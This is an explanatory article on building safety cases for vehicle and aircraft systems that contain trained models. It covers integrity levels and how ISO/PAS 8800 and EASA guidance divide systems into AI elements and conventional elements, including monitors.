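# Separating AI elements from conventional monitoring elements in a safety case

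## Safety cases, integrity levels and the reason for separating AI from conventional parts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The system's builder or operator writes the case, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor decides whether it is convincing. Defence, railway and aerospace projects have used safety cases for decades. When a system contains a trained model, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, engineers usually divide the system into AI and conventional elements before they write the argument. The AI elements are the parts whose behaviour comes from the model, and they follow requirements written for machine learning, while the conventional elements follow existing safety standards for electronics and ordinary software.

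### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts that the system, or part of it, has some property. Evidence is factual material such as test results and analyses. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the person writing the case splits it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support each of the lowest-level ones.

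*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) uses the control system of an industrial press as an example. The top claim is that the control logic contains no faults. One of the narrower claims under it is that the press can close unintentionally only if a component breaks. That claim is supported by tests aimed at the hazard and by a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The argument connects this evidence to the claim. If every combination in the tree includes a broken component, the logic on its own cannot close the press. Kelly had reviewed safety cases that left out the argument and contained hundreds of pages of fault trees with no explanation of what they proved.

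### From a hazard to a requirement on one part

Many of the lower claims state that a part meets its safety requirements, so the safety case depends heavily on where those requirements come from. They start from a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes them from system requirements, which state what the system is for. For example, a system requirement for an automated car is that it must get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it must stay out of a lane if entering it would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could fully meet the system requirement and still violate the safety requirement.

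The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel, where the hazard is rupture. The safety function is to open a valve within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A sensor, a controller and the valve carry out this function together, so each must meet part of the requirement. If the sensor takes half a second to report the pressure, the controller and the valve have 1.5 seconds left.

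ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, calls for evidence that each derived requirement traces to its source and that the derived requirements together are enough to satisfy that source. A part may have its own safety case, which must then fit into the system's safety case. The two may not fit if the part's case depends on assumptions that the rest of the system can't guarantee. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. If the component relies on an infrared camera, its claim holds only while the worker's body heat shows through their clothes. No other component can guarantee that, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what people wear near the machine.

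### Integrity levels

A safety requirement also has an integrity level, which sets how much rigour engineers must apply to it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each tied to the factor by which the safety function must reduce a risk. The factor is between 10 and 100 at SIL 1, and both limits rise tenfold with each level, so SIL 4 covers factors from 10,000 to 100,000. For example, if the risk is one death in about ten years, a SIL 1 function that reduces it eightyfold brings it to one death in about 800 years. The accident becomes rarer but no less severe. The valve on the pressure vessel needs a risk reduction factor of 150, so it falls in SIL 2.

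ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, the most demanding. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether people can still avert the harm). These ratings determine the ASIL, which then applies to the safety goal for that hazard and to the requirements engineers derive from the goal. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs), of which A is the most demanding.

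For software, a higher integrity level mostly means more methods. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in the standard, each recommended more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. For example, graceful degradation, in which a system keeps running with reduced function after an error, is highly recommended at ASIL C and D, while independent parallel redundancy is highly recommended only at ASIL D.

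### Faults, and shortcomings that are not faults

Engineers developed integrity levels to deal with two kinds of fault. Random hardware faults come from physical degradation, and engineers can measure how often they occur. Systematic faults come from mistakes, such as a wrong specification, a software bug or a botched modification. A systematic fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and it remains until somebody changes the design or the process that let it in. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random faults, and the growing importance of systematic faults led to the SIL concept. IEC also reports that, in a British review of 34 control-system incidents, the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but it explains why safety engineers spend so much effort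 on requirements.

Adler and Klaes point out that the numerical failure targets attached to SILs apply only to random hardware faults. All software faults count as systematic, and for those the standards prescribe methods without specifying how effective they must be. A SIL 2 label on software therefore indicates how carefully people developed it, not a measured failure rate.

Sensors and trained models introduced a third category, the functional insufficiency, which is a limit in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers this category for cars. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems into the three categories. A photodetector that loses sensitivity has a random hardware fault, a firmware crash is a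 systematic fault, and airborne particles that scatter a sensor's signal expose a functional insufficiency. Some cases fit more than one category, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside.

ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficiencies, such as a network's inability to recognise some pedestrians, from faults because they call for different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that engineers must now keep two frameworks consistent with each other. An AI element needs both. A memory error can corrupt one of the network's weights (a random fault), a programmer can swap two colour channels in the code that prepares the image (a systematic fault), and a network with no such defect can still miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume (an insufficiency), which more debugging will not fix.

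### Why established software assurance fits trained models badly

Conventional software assurance starts from a complete specification and checks each development step against the one before. Salay and colleagues found that a training set disrupts this process because a set of examples is necessarily incomplete. They also asked how pedestrian recognition could be specified. Partial rules, such as a pedestrian being less than nine feet tall, can filter out absurd detections, but nobody has a set of rules that picks out every pedestrian and nothing else. If somebody did, a programmer could implement those rules and the project would not need a neural network.

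Traceability is also harder with a neural network. For the pressure valve, an assessor can point to the line of code that compares the reading with 2.6 bar. Nobody can point to an equivalent among a neural network's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a requirement may trace only to an entire network or to a broad set of training data.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem to determinism. DO-178C, aviation's software standard, assumes that the same input gives the same output, and a neural network supposedly violates this assumption. This seems to be the weaker form of the objection. A network with frozen weights normally does give the same output for the same input, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, stress that its outputs are neither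 random nor unpredictable. But its behaviour is not linked to any requirement that a person wrote down.

The problem is clearest with code coverage, which measures how many of a program's statements and branches the tests have run. In an ordinary program, a branch that no test reaches points to a missing test or to code that no requirement called for. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, whether the image shows a child or an empty road, so Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a single test case can give 100% coverage. Researchers tried counting activated neurons instead, but that did not help much. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two test inputs gave full neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

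In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on testing with finer coverage measures, and they still list the relation between structural coverage and the actual aims of testing as an open challenge. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites early experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage and either performance or robustness to attack. It also makes an argument that would hold even with a better metric. High neuron coverage means that the tests exercised much of what the network learned, so coverage can be high without exposing blind spots that the test images share with the training images.

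Performance is another reason to separate AI from conventional parts. A SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand. Those figures date from 2022 and depend heavily on the task, so a current model may do much better on a given task, but someone would still have to demonstrate it. Testing alone would require about 30,000 independent, representative trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in 10,000 demands.

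Some conventional methods still work for neural networks. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that some, such as boundary-value tests and fault injection, carry over unchanged. Others need adapting, and some, such as the rule against reusing variable names, do not apply. In aviation, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that selected applications, such as classifying runway signs, have proved compatible with conventional processes up to DAL C. They consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

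### Monitors, and two reasons to separate

A monitor is an element that checks another element's inputs or outputs during operation and can block, limit or replace the output. Suppose a network uses camera images to estimate the distance to the car in front, and the vehicle sets its speed accordingly. A radar measures the same distance, and a short program applies the brakes whenever the radar reading drops below the stopping distance, whatever the network's estimate. Because the program only compares two numbers, engineers can specify it completely, trace every line and test every branch. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) names this simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, because it makes high reliability attainable. But a program this simple may also brake hard for a metal sign above the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et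 al., 2026) calls the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck.

Separation confines the AI-specific work to the parts that need it. Curating data, recording training runs and testing how a model handles unfamiliar inputs is expensive, and none of it would make the radar program safer. Standards bodies are making a similar distinction, as ISO/PAS 8800 does for AI in road vehicles. A third edition of IEC 61508 is due in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft text at BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard alone to one class of AI software and requires a second class to also meet the extra requirements in a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

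The other reason is that designers can place the most demanding requirements on the simpler parts. If the radar program can be trusted to keep a minimum distance, less has to be proved about the network. Bloomfield and colleagues want more confidence in the guards, their word for such checks, than in the AI sensor behind them, and they consider it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the guards altogether. They also warn that conventional parts may end up with more complex requirements than usual, because they have to make up for what cannot be shown about the AI part. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, does not accept a lower assurance level for the network merely because it is one part among many. The safety case has to justify any reduction with an argument about what the monitor catches.

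This leaves three questions. The first is where the boundary runs. The code that scales the camera image contains no trained weights, yet changing it can make the network fail. The second is what evidence each side needs, given that the conventional side has a specification and the AI side has data and an error rate. The third is whether the two sides are safe in combination. Sound cases for the network and the monitor do not guarantee this. For example, if both depend on the same camera, mud on the lens can make them fail together.

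## Dividing a road vehicle system into AI and conventional parts

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), defines the boundary between AI and conventional parts in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), not a full International Standard. It applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It tailors and extends two standards that car makers already follow, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, and both remain in force.

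### From the vehicle function down to the trained model

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, explain how the division works in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). They needed the division to assess a network that estimates the charge of a car battery.

The division starts from the item, ISO 26262's term for a function of the whole vehicle, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front. Engineers analyse the item's hazards, set safety goals and allocate safety requirements to its elements. ISO leaves hazard analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800 because it belongs to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The AI part should therefore already have requirements from the larger system that contains it, called the encompassing system, before engineers apply the AI-specific rules in ISO/PAS 8800.

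Next, engineers identify the AI system, the element that provides the AI-based functionality as a whole. In the distance-keeping car, this could be everything between the raw camera image and the finished distance estimate. They then split the AI system into AI components. A component may prepare the input, process the output or be an AI model, which makes the inferences, such as a trained network with its weights. An AI component need not contain any AI, which makes the term confusing. For example, a routine that shrinks the image to the size the network requires is an AI component even if it is ordinary code.

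Skoglund and colleagues then assign a standard to each part. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and the AI models inside it. ISO 26262 applies to the item, the conventional elements outside the AI system, and any component of the AI system that is not an AI model. Their example is a pre-processing component without AI, which an assessor would judge under ISO 26262 even though it is inside the AI system.

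Some components mix ordinary code with an AI model. The training requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 covers both components that are AI models and components that contain them, according to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for BSI that works through a traffic-sign detector. The practical answer is to keep splitting components until each part either is a model or contains none.

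ISO's text supports most of this reading. The scope statement gives the trained AI model and the AI system as examples of AI elements in a vehicle, the two levels that Skoglund and colleagues place under ISO/PAS 8800. Clause 6 covers how ISO 26262 applies to developing AI systems and maps the layers of the two documents onto each other.

The boundary is less clear around the model itself. Hawkins lists a requirement that developers still fulfil ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and classic systematic faults. Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, that annex tailored part 4 of ISO 26262, on system-level development, and part 6, on software. Annex F covers identifying software units, the smallest pieces that developers can test separately, in systems that use neural networks. Both annexes are non-binding guidance, but they suggest that ISO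 26262 still applies inside the model, to the code that multiplies the weights and the chip that stores them. ISO/PAS 8800 adds what ISO 26262 lacks for behaviour that comes from training.

The table applies the division to the distance-keeping car, including the radar program that monitors its network.

| Part | AI or not | Governing standard | Main work products |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Distance keeping** (item) | Contains an AI system | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | Hazard analysis, safety goals, technical safety concept, safety case |
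| **1.1 Camera** | No | ISO 26262; ISO 21448 for sensing limits | Hardware requirements and tests, conditions that defeat the camera |
| **1.2 Camera-based distance estimation** (AI system) | Yes | ISO/PAS 8800 | Input space definition, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies, assurance argument |
| **1.2.1 Image preparation** (AI component) | No | ISO 26262 | Software requirements, unit design, test reports |
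| **1.2.2 Distance network** (AI model) | Yes | ISO/PAS 8800; ISO 26262 for hardware faults and coding mistakes | Dataset requirements, trained model, safety analysis, verification report |
| **1.2.3 Smoothing across frames** (AI component) | No | ISO 26262 | Software requirements, unit design, test reports |
| **1.3 Radar** | No | ISO 26262; ISO 21448 for sensing limits | Hardware requirements and tests, conditions that defeat the radar |
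| **1.4 Radar braking program** (monitor) | No | ISO 26262 | Software safety requirements, unit and integration tests |
| **1.5 Brake controller** | No | ISO 26262 | Hardware and software safety requirements, test reports |

Image preparation is hard to classify because it is conventional software, but changes to it can affect how the network performs. In Hawkins's camera pipeline, this step evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It can also reject an image that is too dark or too noisy, or that comes from a damaged camera, so that the network can rely on certain characteristics of the images it receives. Engineers can specify and test these functions in the usual way, so ISO 26262 fits. But suppose a developer replaces the resizing routine with one that produces slightly sharper edges. The new routine passes every resizing test, but the network, which was trained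 on softer images, starts to misjudge distances.

Unit tests of the routine would not reveal this, but ISO/PAS 8800 also requires tests of the integrated AI system, which run the routine and the network together. So it makes sense to count the routine as part of the AI system while leaving its code under ISO 26262. Moving the radar program into the AI system would likewise leave it under the same standard, since it contains no model, but the program would then have to go through the AI system's integration tests.

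### When ISO 21448 applies

ISO 21448 applies when safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings and that awareness comes from sensors and processing algorithms. ISO singles out emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1, where the car assists with steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives itself everywhere. The distance-keeping car therefore falls under all three documents. An engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. Skoglund and colleagues also do not use ISO 21448 for their battery estimator.

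The engine controller's developers still have to look for functional insufficiencies, because ISO/PAS 8800 extends the concept to AI systems in general and includes a causal model for tracing their causes. For example, a network might choose a harmful fuel mixture at an altitude missing from its training data. ISO 26262 fits this case poorly because nothing has broken and nobody has made a coding mistake, and ISO 21448 does not apply because the network does not sense the road. Before ISO/PAS 8800, neither standard adequately covered such cases.

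### What the AI-specific process adds

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) counted 49 binding requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 for their Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. The requirements are in clauses 7 to 15, each of which ends with a list of documents and other work products that the developer must produce.

The technical work starts with the safety requirements allocated to the AI system from the vehicle. A requirement such as "report the distance accurately enough for the car to stop" is little help to someone training a network. Developers first define the input space, which includes situations on the road, such as rain or darkness, and the format and resolution of the camera data. They then write refined AI safety requirements over that space, such as a maximum error for each range of distances. According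 to Hawkins, each refined requirement must trace either to something outside the AI system, such as an allocated requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. Developers must also justify the refined requirements as a reasonable way to achieve the original ones.

Developers must also justify their choice of AI technology and examine how the development environment differs from the hardware in the car. For example, they often compress a network so that it runs fast enough on a vehicle's chip, and the compressed network may estimate distances differently from the version they tested on a server.

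Data has its own lifecycle, which runs from gathering and creation through safety analysis, verification and validation to maintenance. In the dataset safety analysis, which has no close counterpart in conventional software development, developers look for gaps in the data that could lead the model to violate a safety requirement. For example, if the recordings for the distance network contain few motorcycles, the developers write a dataset requirement for more motorcycle data and trace it to the AI safety requirement that the gap puts at risk.

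The safety analysis of the AI system focuses on insufficiencies. Skoglund and colleagues expect engineers to reuse or adapt some familiar techniques, including fault trees. When a test exposes an error, engineers assess how dangerous it is and look for its root cause, which may be in the requirements, the datasets or the model design. The remedy depends on what they find and can be a change to the development process.

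ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for confidence in the AI frameworks and software tools used to build the model. A defect in the training software could affect the weights in every car, even if the developers' own code is correct. Clause 14 covers collecting field data once the cars are on the road, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining with fresh validation and approval. Skoglund and colleagues want in-service monitoring to keep checking the assumptions behind the training data. For the distance network, a new type of vehicle with an unusual rear end could undermine one of those assumptions.

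### Reporting shortfalls to the encompassing system

A conventional program that misses a requirement normally goes back to its programmer to be fixed, but an AI system may still miss its requirement after months of retraining. As Hawkins describes ISO/PAS 8800, developers must tell the team responsible for the encompassing system if the AI system does not fully meet its AI safety requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. They also record known insufficiencies and the regions of the input space where each one occurs.

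Skoglund and colleagues write that a shortfall may arise because suitable training and test data are hard to find, or because the model generalises poorly to new conditions. The evidence may also be too thin to establish that the system complies, so a network that works well can still cause a shortfall if nobody can demonstrate that it does.

Suppose the distance network stays within its error limit everywhere except in heavy rain at night. The vehicle team can exclude those conditions from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function may operate, or add a different type of sensor or some other redundancy. Each option affects other parts of the vehicle. If the team excludes heavy rain, some part of the car has to recognise it, and that part gains a new safety requirement. If a radar takes over part of the network's job, ISO 26262's rules for splitting an integrity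 level between parts (ASIL decomposition) may apply. The AI system's developers then receive revised requirements and check them against what the network can do.

This procedure depends on how precisely the developers describe the problem. The vehicle team can exclude conditions defined by a rainfall rate and a light level, provided that the car can measure both, but "performs worse in bad weather" is too vague to define an exclusion. Some shortfalls can also trigger a response while the car is driving. In Hawkins's pipeline, for example, rejecting an image during the preparation step can trigger a mechanism in the encompassing system that puts the vehicle into a safe state.

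### Common mistakes in drawing the tree

One mistake is to label the whole function AI because it contains a neural network. The brake controller then falls under rules about datasets, although it has no dataset. More seriously, the hazard analysis may be left out, because ISO/PAS 8800 does not contain one and relies on the vehicle-level work to supply it.

The opposite mistake is to hide a trained model inside a part with a conventional name. A box marked "noise filter" may contain a formula that averages neighbouring pixels, or it may contain a second neural network. A trained filter could smooth away a distant motorcycle before the distance network receives the image, and without the AI-specific process nobody would have checked which vehicles its training data included. It is more useful to classify a part by whether its behaviour came from training than by what the supplier calls it.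 However, a trained part does not always need the whole AI-specific process. ISO accepts that ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technology. This technology corresponds to the lowest class in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry report on AI in safety functions.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) warn against excluding a part from further safety analysis because the hazard analysis gave it no ASIL under ISO 26262. Engineers classify such parts as QM, short for quality management, and often exclude them. The researchers examined a hands-off driving feature in a car whose driver remains responsible. An AI perception component checks whether the road and conditions suit the feature. If it wrongly finds that they do, the driver may let go of the wheel where the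 car still needs manual steering.

The researchers rated unintended activation as QM under ISO 26262. Their ISO 21448 analysis gave the event a severity of 2 (severe injuries, survival probable) and a controllability of 2 (normally controllable), which was enough to require an assessment of the residual risk. The two results are compatible because ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL to that combination at the two lowest exposure levels, while ISO 21448 calls for further evaluation whenever severity and controllability are both above zero.

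The researchers assumed that the residual risk was above the acceptable level, so the example shows how a QM label can conceal a hazard but not how often this happens. It still matters for dividing the system, because ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant wherever safety requirements can foreseeably fall on AI. If an ISO 21448 analysis places a requirement on the perception component, the component needs the AI-specific process even without an ASIL.

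A decomposition tree can also leave out parts that lie outside the vehicle. A roadside camera may detect objects for the car, and a remote server may monitor the fleet. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, but it does cover the interaction between that AI and the AI in the car. A tree limited to parts inside the car would omit this interaction along with the external AI. The tree should therefore show the roadside camera as an external source and list the assumptions about its messages that the car's own parts rely on.

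### A separate argument for each project

ISO 26262 recommends specific software techniques for each ASIL, while ISO/PAS 8800 gives examples of measures but no comparable set of recommendations. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore build its own assurance argument for its AI elements.

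Developers must define "sufficient measures" to ensure that the AI components fulfil their requirements, and they must argue that those measures are effective. No clause specifies how many motorcycle images are sufficient for the distance network. The developers have to propose a number and justify it, and an assessor has to decide whether to accept the justification.

ISO's reasoning seems sound, since a minimum dataset size for a distance network would mean nothing for an engine controller. But it makes the assessor's job much harder. Two teams could build nearly identical networks, present quite different evidence and both claim conformity, and the assessor would have little established practice to compare them with. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers about how the industry uses ISO/PAS 8800. Some knew the document, but the interviews revealed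 no formal use of it. Two thirds of the twelve worked in Sweden, and the document was less than two years old, so the result may reflect early adoption more than the document's quality.

### The revision under way in late 2026

ISO has been planning to replace the 2024 edition since early 2026 and marked it as due for revision on 10 February. On 16 March, ISO abandoned one project, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have remained a publicly available specification. Two successors, both planned as full International Standards, entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain the definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain the general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle.

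Part 2 will apply to any AI technology and any vehicle application. ISO intends later parts to add application examples and more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. This could restore some of the detail that ISO considered impossible in 2024. DIN, the German standards body, also lists two companion reports in preparation, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, both begun on 2 June 2026.

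The new standards still have to be drafted, commented on and voted on, so the 2024 edition remains the one to use in December 2026. The boundary between AI and conventional parts could still change. The 2024 scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, whereas the new scope lists only "AI errors". The effect on the split with ISO 26262 will depend on how Part 1 defines that term. A team dividing a system now would benefit from recording the definitions it used for each part, so that it can find the affected labels if the definitions change.

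## Dividing an aircraft system into AI and conventional parts

Aircraft engineers also divide a system before they decide which rules apply to each part, but their AI unit includes both the trained model and the ordinary code that prepares its input and processes its output. EASA describes the procedure in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a concept paper from March 2024. The paper has no legal force of its own, but EASA refers to it in individual certification projects, where the regulator and the company seeking approval agree in writing on how to handle whatever the existing rules don't cover.

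### From the system down to its items

An AI-based system consists of subsystems, at least one of which uses AI. An AI-based subsystem contains at least one AI/ML constituent, a group of hardware and software items that support one of the subsystem's functions. At least one of these items contains a trained model and is therefore an AI/ML item. The constituent also includes the conventional items that the model needs for pre-processing and post-processing. EASA calls parts without a model "traditional" and leaves them to existing guidance.

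One example is a landing aid that finds the runway in camera images and shows the pilot how far the aircraft has strayed from the approach path. A separate program compares its result with the position from satellite navigation and blanks the display if the two disagree. The table shows one way to divide this system. ARP4754B is the aviation standard for developing whole systems, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware.

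| Part | Kind of unit | Trained model | Main guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landing aid** | AI-based system | Yes | ARP4754B |
| **1. Camera** | Conventional subsystem | No | DO-254, DO-178C |
| **2. Runway finding** | AI-based subsystem | Yes | ARP4754B |
| **2.1 Runway constituent** | AI/ML constituent | Yes | Learning assurance |
| **2.1.1 Image preparation** | Conventional software item | No | DO-178C |
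| **2.1.2 Runway network** | AI/ML item | Yes | Learning assurance, then DO-178C for the code |
| **2.1.3 Position calculation** | Conventional software item | No | DO-178C |
| **2.2 Satellite comparison** (monitor) | Conventional software item | No | DO-178C |
| **3. Cockpit display** | Conventional subsystem | No | DO-178C, DO-254 |

The applicant divides the system by analysing its functions. EASA first asks for a description of the users, their tasks and the operating conditions. Objective CO-06 then calls for a functional analysis of the system down to the lowest level. Engineers break each high-level function into sub-functions and allocate these to subsystems, constituents and items. EASA expects them to separate AI items from the rest at this stage, classing any item that receives an AI function as an AI/ML item. In the landing aid, showing the deviation from the approach path breaks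 down into taking an image, preparing it, locating the runway's corners, calculating the aircraft's position, checking it and drawing the result. A model is used only to locate the corners.

The timing matters because engineers use the same breakdown in the functional hazard assessment, where they work out what would happen if each function failed. They therefore know which functions depend on training when they decide how serious each failure is. If a developer later replaces the position formula with a second network, this changes the allocation of functions as well as the code, and the safety assessment has to take the change into account.

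EASA also assigns the whole system an AI level based on how much authority the human keeps. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it can act under that person's oversight, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. The landing aid is at level 1 because the pilot still flies the aircraft. EASA warns applicants against dividing the system into small functions to classify it, because nobody is supposed to supervise each function separately. The AI level is easy to confuse with the integrity level, which depends on the consequences of failure, so a system at AI level 1 can still be highly critical.

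The constituent also has its own ODD, which is usually narrower than the operational domain of the whole system. It adds parameters that matter to the model but that a pilot would never mention, such as image blur caused by vibration. For example, the landing aid might have to work in light snow while the network works only in clear air. The applicant must then provide a way to detect snow and keep the operation safe when it appears. EASA acknowledges that detecting such a limit is much harder for images than for a few numerical readings.

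EASA states objectives and leaves much of the method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for breaking down the system's functions and defining the constituent's ODD.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They refine requirements on the way down, build the part at the bottom, and test it against those requirements on the way up. For an AI/ML constituent, EASA joins two Vs into a W. The first V produces a trained model, and the second converts it into a form that runs on the aircraft. Other parts of the system go through their own ordinary V at the same time.

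Learning assurance is the planned activities that show developers have found and corrected errors in the data-driven part of the work. The constituent must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with data it has not seen before and remain robust in adverse conditions. Developers start by writing requirements for the constituent and its data, including how accurate the labels must be and how independent the test images must be from the training images. They then collect, label and prepare the data and split it into training, validation and test sets. After training, they measure the model's performance and check its stability, for example by adding sensor noise to the images. They also test it in rare conditions and on inputs outside its ODD.

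The second V starts when the developers freeze the model and record its description. The work then becomes much more conventional, because the frozen network is an exact list of operations and weights. A programmer can implement it line by line and trace the code back to it. DO-178C fits this task, but it can't establish whether the weights are any good, so that evidence has to come from the first V.

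The division between AI and conventional parts is less clear for hardware. EASA expects the current guidance to cover programmable and custom chips, but not graphics processors or other AI accelerators. The parts of these accelerators can interfere with each other in complex ways, and the timing of their operations may vary. If the landing aid runs on a graphics processor, the team needs additional hardware guidance even though the processor contains no trained model of its own.

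### Checking the implemented model against the trained one

Developers rarely install a trained network on the aircraft unchanged. They remove the parts needed only for training, convert the rest to a format that the aircraft's computer accepts, and often change the arithmetic to make it faster. For example, if the computer stores weights as multiples of 1/256, a weight of 0.30 becomes 77/256, or about 0.3008.

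Ordinary software tests can miss the effect of such a change. If the code is required to multiply by 77/256 and does so, it passes, but the entire calculation determines whether thousands of small roundings move the detected runway by one pixel or by fifty. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot verify fidelity to the trained model in individual items and must assess it after integration into the system or software. One likely reason is that designers may split the model across several items, with some layers on an accelerator and others on the main processor. No single item then produces an output to compare with the trained model's.

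EASA asks for checks at several stages. Before implementation, developers set a tolerance for the difference between the two models' outputs. They confirm that each conversion step preserves the properties they care about, and they send any optimisation that changes the model's behaviour back to the learning process. They then run the test images through the implemented model and pass the measured performance to the safety assessment. Finally, they test the constituent on the actual computer and inside its subsystem, with representative connections to the camera and other parts.

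This last setting can reveal problems unrelated to rounding. For example, the camera might deliver its colour channels in a different order from the recorded test images, so that the runway appears blue in the network's input. The implementation would then fail in the aircraft even if it matched the trained model perfectly on the stored images.

### The limits on integrity levels

Aviation bases its levels on the worst effect of a failure. Level A covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B hazardous, C major and D minor. In the 2024 paper, EASA says it will initially accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, the highest level allowed is D.

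EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience with its guidance and that nobody has yet settled on an acceptable method for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It expects generalisation bounds, which limit how much a model's performance can drop on new data, to be particularly hard to establish for unsupervised learning.

A second rule prohibits lowering the level of an item inside a constituent. Aircraft designers can normally give an item a lower level than the function it supports if independent items protect against its errors. Suppose the runway constituent is at level C, and its position calculation rejects impossibly wide runways. The developer proposes level D for the network because the width check would catch its worst mistakes. The network stays at level C under the 2024 paper's rule.

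The rule also prevents a designer from splitting one network into several items and arguing that each contributes too little to need the full level. To get credit for a check, the designer has to place it outside the constituent and justify it in the system's safety assessment. The satellite comparison is outside, so the assessment can consider it when allocating a level to the constituent as a whole. Read this way, the paper excludes AI from any role in which the constituent itself would need level A or B, but not from every system with a level A function.

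Different constituents may have different levels. A second network in the same aircraft might read taxiway signs after landing, with only minor consequences if it failed. It could be at level D while the runway network remained at level C. Designers therefore have a reason to define constituents by function. If they put both networks in one constituent for convenience, they could not develop the sign reader at the lower level.

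### European rulemaking in late 2026

EASA has started to turn the concept paper into formal rules, and published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, so it keeps the main scope of the 2024 paper.

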